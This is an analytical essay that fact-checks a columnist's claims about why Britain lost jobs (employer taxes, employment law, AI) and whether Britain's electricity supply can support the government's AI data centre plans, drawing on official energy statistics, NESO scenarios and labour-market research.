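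The first cause he named was Rachel Reeves's increase in employers' National Insurance, a tax on wages. She had raised the rate and lowered the annual pay at which it starts from £9,100 to £5,000, which Clark considered especially harsh on firms with part-time staff. At the new rate of 15 per cent, an employer paying a part-timer £9,000 a year went from owing nothing to owing £600, unless an allowance for small employers covered it. Hotels, pubs and restaurants, which employ many part-timers and can't easily replace them with a chatbot, lost more payrolled workers in 2025 than any other sector.

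His second explanation for the 171,000 lost jobs was the Employment Rights Act, which strengthens trade unions, guarantees hours and gives workers earlier protection against unfair dismissal. The Chartered Institute of Personnel and Development, the professional body for human resources staff, had found in a survey of 2,000 employers that 37 per cent planned to hire less. Clark wrote that these employers attributed this more to the Act than to AI. However, the Act became law in December 2025, after the jobs had gone, so it can explain the losses only if employers acted in advance.

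Clark's figures for self-employment fit his argument less well. The number of self-employed people rose by 76,000 between the summer of 2024 and early 2025, to 4.342 million, which he plausibly put down to firms using freelances to avoid the tax. But by the third quarter of 2025 it had dropped to 4.066 million. Firms don't pay employers' National Insurance on freelances, who also have no right to claim unfair dismissal, so the two causes Clark blames should have pushed the number up. A weak economy could explain the fall. AI could also explain part of it, since a magazine that no longer wants a freelance's stories can stop buying them, as Bagwell discovered.

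British policy can't be the whole explanation. According to Deloitte's *Is AI driving unemployment?*, unemployment has risen across much of the industrial world since late 2022.

Clark had good support for the narrower claim that AI had not caused most of the British job losses. The forecasting firm Oxford Economics wrote in a note quoted by City AM that companies "don’t appear to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale". It argued that if they were, output per worker should be accelerating. Later American figures are consistent with this. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026) reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* that growth in output per hour was at the low end of its range over the previous two years.

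Clark closed with a joke that weakens his headline. AI bots have no rights against unfair dismissal and don't tend to join unions, he wrote, so a government that wanted AI to take people's jobs "couldn’t be doing better". If he is right, tax and technology both contribute to job losses. When a hotel replaces a receptionist with software because she has become more expensive to employ, it makes no sense to blame only the tax or only the software. Higher labour costs also give firms a reason to buy the labour-saving technology that Clark, in the BT column, had wanted them to buy, though he would no doubt prefer them to do it without a push from the Treasury.

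### Young workers

The best evidence that AI is reducing employment concerns people at the start of their careers, whom Clark's totals do not show separately. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Clark more or less shares their view that there has been no widespread displacement. But the same researchers had reported an early version of the gap in August 2025, two months before he dismissed talk of a jobs bloodbath.

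*What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), similarly concludes that AI's effect on overall employment is likely to be small, though it may be part of the reason new graduates are struggling. Free (2026), in *Employment data shows the early signs of AI job disruption*, goes further, arguing from American data that AI is already reshaping work.

In February, Clark had used France as a warning about employment law, arguing that heavy regulation protects some existing jobs but leads to fewer new ones. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in the total number employed. His argument would lead us to expect roughly this pattern if AI were reducing the demand for staff, since French firms can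 stop recruiting more easily than they can dismiss people. But strict law can't be the only cause, because young Americans' position in the job market has also weakened, even though most American employers can dismiss staff at will.

However, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026) reported that youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. An ordinary slump in recruitment would produce the same pattern, and it would hurt school-leavers and graduates most because they are applying for their first jobs. They would also be hurt most by the cuts in hiring that British employers told the personnel institute they planned, whether the reason was tax, the new Act or software.

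## The 2026 column on electricity for AI

In February 2026, Clark argued in The Spectator's *The glaring flaw in Keir Starmer’s AI plan* (2026) that Britain would not have enough electricity for the AI industry its government wanted. The column appeared nine days before he blamed tax and employment law for Britain's job losses.

The plan was the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Starmer launched as prime minister in January 2025 to raise economic growth. Just Security's *Throwing Caution to the Wind* describes it as 50 recommendations drafted by the venture capitalist Matt Clifford. It led to AI Growth Zones, areas where the government promises faster planning approval and grid connections for data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. Tim Shipman, the magazine's political editor, counted five zones in a companion feature, *Is Keir Starmer prepared for the AI-pocalypse?*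 (2026). Clark mocked Starmer for once suggesting that AI would help fill potholes. According to The Spectator's *The fatal flaw in Starmer’s AI plan to save Britain* (2025), Starmer had only promised that it would "spot potholes more quickly".

Clark's case depends on two units, the gigawatt and the terawatt-hour. Gigawatts measure how fast a country or a building is using electricity at a given moment, and terawatt-hours measure how much it uses in total over a period. A data centre that drew one gigawatt all year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours, because a year has 8,760 hours and a terawatt is 1,000 gigawatts.

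Clark begins by claiming that AI's demand for electricity is growing faster than engineers can make it more efficient. British power stations produce about three-quarters as much electricity as they did in 2000, and imports, which totalled 43.7 terawatt-hours in 2024, fill the gap. In official scenarios, annual consumption rises from 290 terawatt-hours to between 638 and 947 by 2050, and Clark says those figures leave out AI. A grid that relies on wind and sun would also need far more storage than anyone is building. He concludes that the government's energy policy cannot support its AI policy.

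### Bicycles and chatbots

Clark took his evidence on efficiency from the magazine MIT Technology Review. He wrote that Meta's Llama model, when asked to plan a trip to Istanbul, used enough electricity to ride an e-bike six feet, and that a larger version used enough for 400 feet. These distances fit the magazine's measurements, which Willison, a software developer, summarised on his blog as 114 joules a reply for the small model and 6,706 for the large one. Masley, in *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*, disliked some of the article's framing but praised the estimates for including the energy that data centres use for things like cooling.

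But Meta released the two models on the same day in July 2024, so the comparison shows that a big model uses more electricity than a small one but doesn't show whether consumption is rising faster than efficiency.

Clark's other example is better. In August 2024, a Chinese video model, CogVideoX, used as much electricity to make a five-second clip as an e-bike uses to travel one mile. Three months later, an improved version used enough for 38 miles. Energy Central's *We did the math on AI’s energy footprint* gives the same 38 miles, or 3.4 million joules. The electricity needed for text has, if anything, fallen. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that a typical reply from a free chatbot takes about 0.6 watt-hours (roughly 2,200 joules), including a share of the energy used to develop the model. That is a third of what the large Llama model used.

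Clark is still right about the total, because people now ask for far more replies, and for pictures, video and computer code. American data centres used about as much electricity in 2017 as in 2005, then doubled their use by 2023. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero estimates in *DUKES 2026 Chapter 5* (2026), its annual electricity statistics, that British data centres used 1.3 terawatt-hours in 2020 and 4.5 in 2024. Clark would have done better to leave out the bicycles and use British figures like these, although the department had not yet published these estimates when he wrote.

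How much of the country's electricity that represents depends on what counts as a data centre. The official estimate comes to about 1.4 per cent, but Shah (2026) explains in *Data centre electricity consumption in Great Britain, 2020* that it leaves out centres that organisations run for their own use. Electric Insights' *AI and data centres push up Britain’s electricity demand* puts the share at 2.5 per cent, and IET's *UK and US data centres now consume around 6% of national electricity* reports an industry body's figure of about 6 per cent. That would be about 19 terawatt-hours, more than four times the official estimate, and companies' own server rooms seem unlikely to account for all of the difference.

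### The Stargate comparison

Clark cited "the Trump administration's Stargate Project" as an example of what is coming. He said it would spend $500 billion on ten American data centres that would together use up to 50 gigawatts, "nearly twice Britain's average energy consumption last year".

Clark's own figure for Britain, 290 terawatt-hours a year, can be used to check that. It equals an average of 33 gigawatts (290,000 gigawatt-hours divided by 8,760 hours), so 50 gigawatts is about one and a half times the average. *Britain's Energy Explained*, published by the National Energy System Operator (NESO), the public corporation that runs the grid, gives 288 terawatt-hours for 2025, which leads to the same result. Clark may have used a measure of demand that ignores small generators such as rooftop solar panels, which would produce a lower average. He could have made a more striking comparison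 that was also true, since 50 gigawatts is more than the 46 gigawatts NESO recorded when demand peaked in 2025.

Clark's figure of 50 gigawatts is doubtful. When OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced new Stargate sites in September 2025, they described the whole project as a commitment of $500 billion and 10 gigawatts. That is a fifth of Clark's figure, and less than a third of Britain's average consumption. He seems to have multiplied ten sites by five gigawatts each, and Shipman similarly writes of American companies building "ten or so 5-gigawatt data centres". Stargate also does not belong to the Trump administration. Scientific American's *AI Needs to Be More Energy-Efficient* describes it as a company with private backers that Trump announced his support for.

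The British government's target is much smaller than Stargate, at 6 gigawatts of AI-ready data centres by 2030. If they all ran at full power all year, they would use about 53 terawatt-hours, or 18 per cent of the electricity Britain uses now. That would be a serious addition to demand on the grid.

### Output and capacity

Clark wrote that "Britain's capacity for generating electricity is going backwards", citing the fact that power stations produce three-quarters as much as they did in 2000. His figure is accurate. DESNZ puts generation in 2025 at 293.6 terawatt-hours, 22 per cent below 2000, and the 2024 figure was slightly lower. Clark also said that Britain had cut two gigawatt-hours of coal, gas and nuclear output for each one it gained from wind and sun. That is about right too, though the ratio drops to roughly 1.6 if one counts all renewables, including the plant matter burned in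 power stations.

But a fall in output does not necessarily mean a fall in capacity, which is how much power stations could produce. By DESNZ's measure, which marks down wind and solar to allow for the weather, Britain has lost 23 gigawatts of fossil fuel capacity since 2000 and gained 25 gigawatts of renewables. The closure of old nuclear stations pulled total capacity down, but in 2025 it rose by 1.3 per cent to 74.5 gigawatts, the first increase since 2017.

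Electricity output fell mainly because demand fell. Britain used about 390 terawatt-hours in 2000 and 323 in 2025, a drop of 67, while generation dropped by about 83. Lower demand therefore accounts for around four-fifths of the fall in generation, although high prices may be one reason customers bought less. Clark mentions some of the other causes, including LED bulbs and the decline of heavy industry. He then writes that generation has "plunged far faster than demand", but generation fell by 22 per cent and demand by 17 per cent.

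Clark's import figures match the official ones, which show that Britain imported about four times as much electricity as it exported in 2024. He treats this as a sign of weakness, but DESNZ says Britain tends to import when European electricity is cheaper, and it is odd for a free trader to object to that. In 2025 exports rose by 38 per cent and net imports fell by 11 per cent. His point about reliability is stronger, because the usual flow reversed in 2022, when several French nuclear stations were out of action. Britain can't be sure of French electricity on a cold, still evening when France needs it too.

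The same statistics contain stronger evidence for Clark's argument than the comparison with 2000. Winter peak demand across the UK rose by 8.8 per cent to 51.5 gigawatts, which was 83 per cent of the major power producers' capacity, up six percentage points in a year. Nuclear output fell to its lowest since the 1980s. Clark wrote that the long fall in demand had "started to flatten", but Electric Insights found that demand had grown for two years running, for the first time in more than 20 years, and that data centres were partly responsible.

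### NESO's scenarios

NESO's annual Future Energy Scenarios set out possible routes to net zero. Clark wrongly calls them predictions. His upper figure for 2050, 947 terawatt-hours, also looks high. NESO's summary, *Bold and sustained action on clean energy “imperative” now and beyond 2030* (2025), describes demand rising "nearly threefold" from 290 terawatt-hours, but 947 would be about 3.3 times as much. He may have included demand that the summary leaves out, such as electricity for making hydrogen.

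His more serious mistake is about AI. "It doesn't even mention AI", he wrote of the scenarios, "whose demand for power is growing far more quickly." But NESO counts AI's electricity under data centres. In written evidence to Parliament's Environmental Audit Committee, NESO said its 2025 scenarios put data centre capacity in 2030 at between 3.7 and 6.3 gigawatts. Its main forecast was 5.2 gigawatts, using just over 20 terawatt-hours a year.

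NESO, which Clark accused of overlooking AI, had also finished a study of data centre growth in January 2025. It used the study in the scenarios, and the study also informed the recommendations of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Clark was attacking.

Clark could have argued instead that NESO's forecast was too low. Twenty terawatt-hours a year is an average of 2.3 gigawatts, or 44 per cent of the 5.2 gigawatts of capacity NESO expects by 2030. There are good reasons for such a gap. Companies told NESO that a new data centre takes an average of seven years to build up its demand, and some large ones may never use their full connection. But developers have asked for 72.8 gigawatts of connections up to 2039, fourteen times the capacity expected by 2030. The average British data centre in 2025 was 12 megawatts, while 40 of the 173 projects waiting to join the high-voltage network want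 between 500 and 1,500 megawatts each.

If developers built all of this and used 44 per cent of it, data centres would consume about 280 terawatt-hours a year, nearly as much as the whole country does today. NESO expects far less, because many of the projects are speculative, but it admits that it can't tell how many will drop out. A columnist can reasonably worry about a forecast that uncertain.

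### Salt caverns

Clark returns in the column to storage, which was central to his case in *Not Zero*. He cites NESO's projection that storage will grow from 37 gigawatt-hours in 2024 to between 150 and 200 in 2050. He says the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, thought this "a gross underestimate" and wanted a 1,000-fold increase.

The academy published *Large-scale electricity storage* (2023) almost two years before those scenarios, so it could not have had a view of them. However, in the accompanying press release, *UK government must kick-start the construction of large-scale electricity storage* (2023), it warned that the government did not then foresee storage on the scale required.

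The two numbers also cover different kinds of storage. The Royal Society used 37 years of weather data to calculate what wind and solar farms would have produced each hour, and compared this with an assumed demand of 570 terawatt-hours a year. Wind varies over decades as well as days, so a grid with no other large source of power would have to store energy from windy years for calm ones. That would take 60 to 100 terawatt-hours of hydrogen, kept in caverns made by dissolving underground salt. The figure of "over 1000 times" compares this with Britain's existing pumped hydro reservoirs, which hold about 30 gigawatt-hours. NESO's 150 to 200 gigawatt-hours covers batteries, reservoirs and similar stores, but not hydrogen, which its scenarios treat separately.

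Clark missed this distinction, which is why he complains that "battery storage is not coming on nearly fast enough". The Royal Society never expected batteries to provide large-scale storage, because enough of them would be too expensive. It concluded that wind and solar with large-scale storage could meet all of Britain's electricity demand in 2050, which is nearly the opposite of Clark's conclusion. It estimated that this electricity would cost an average of £52 to £92 a megawatt-hour in 2021 prices. The wholesale price was about £46 in the 2010s and more than £200 for most of 2022.

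Still, the report is not much comfort to ministers. Britain would need up to 900 caverns and has three that store hydrogen, in use since 1972. The Royal Society wanted construction to start immediately. The report also assumes demand below the bottom of the range Clark quotes, and higher demand would generally mean more storage, but it leaves out imports and some existing sources of power, which would reduce the need. Clark doesn't mention the caverns, though he could have built a strong paragraph on them.

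However, the argument about storage concerns 2050, and the government wants its data centres by 2030. Until the storage caverns exist, gas-fired power stations will cover most calm days, as they do now. That makes the climate targets harder to meet, but data centres can still run.

### Prices and connections

People closer to the industry agree with Clark that electricity is the bottleneck, but they worry about its price and the wait for a grid connection, neither of which Clark discusses. Clifford, who wrote the plan, told Shipman that AI was "fundamentally an energy issue" and that he had seen the least progress on energy. He called Britain the most expensive country in Europe to run an AI data centre. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, said that Britain was doing well on talent but lacked energy, capital and computing power. Shipman reported that British industry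 paid four times as much for energy as American industry, and that Britain had 1.8 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2025 and was on course to miss its target of 6 gigawatts.

Shipman's feature also contains the most direct evidence of a clash between net zero and AI. Ed Miliband, the energy secretary, sat on the AI Energy Council, which the government had set up to plan the industry's power supply. An unnamed official complained that Miliband had a limited number of grid connections and would rather give them to wind farms than to data centres. Anonymous officials often hold grudges, so this complaint deserves some caution. The government's published record of the council's June 2025 meeting describes more ordinary work, including a project on grid connections and a presentation by NESO on data centres.

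The government had already addressed much of this three months before Clark's column. In *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025), it promised the zones priority for connections and said that developers could build their own high-voltage lines. It also offered cheaper electricity to data centres in places where they would ease the strain on the grid. It is also backing a large nuclear station at Sizewell in Suffolk and small reactors at Wylfa in north Wales, but neither will produce power before the 2030s, so they can't help with the 2030 target.

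Location matters because Scotland often has more wind power than the lines can carry south. Consumers then pay wind farms to switch off and gas power stations elsewhere to switch on. In *Growing energy demand in Scotland could help lower long term bills* (2026), NESO argued that data centres near the wind farms could use some of this surplus and reduce everyone's costs. But NESO expects at most a fifth of future data centre demand to go to Scotland. Many data centres need to be near their users, and those in Scotland would still need another source of power on calm days.

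Britain's electricity supply improved after Clark wrote his column. DESNZ's *Energy Trends June 2026* (2026) reported record renewable output in the first quarter of the year, at 53.1 per cent of generation. Wind generation rose by 30 per cent and electricity exports by 45 per cent. But Energy UK's *response to Risks and opportunities to the sustainability of data centres* (2026), from the energy companies' trade body, cites a forecast that data centres' share of British electricity demand will rise from 1 or 2 per cent to 12 per cent.

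There was less progress on connections. CETEx's *UK Data Centres* (2026), published in July by a research centre at the London School of Economics, found that data centres were lengthening the queue and competing for the electricians and engineers who build wind farms and power lines. Giving AI Growth Zones priority helps the data centres inside them but may lengthen the wait for everyone else, including factories that want to replace their gas boilers with electric ones.
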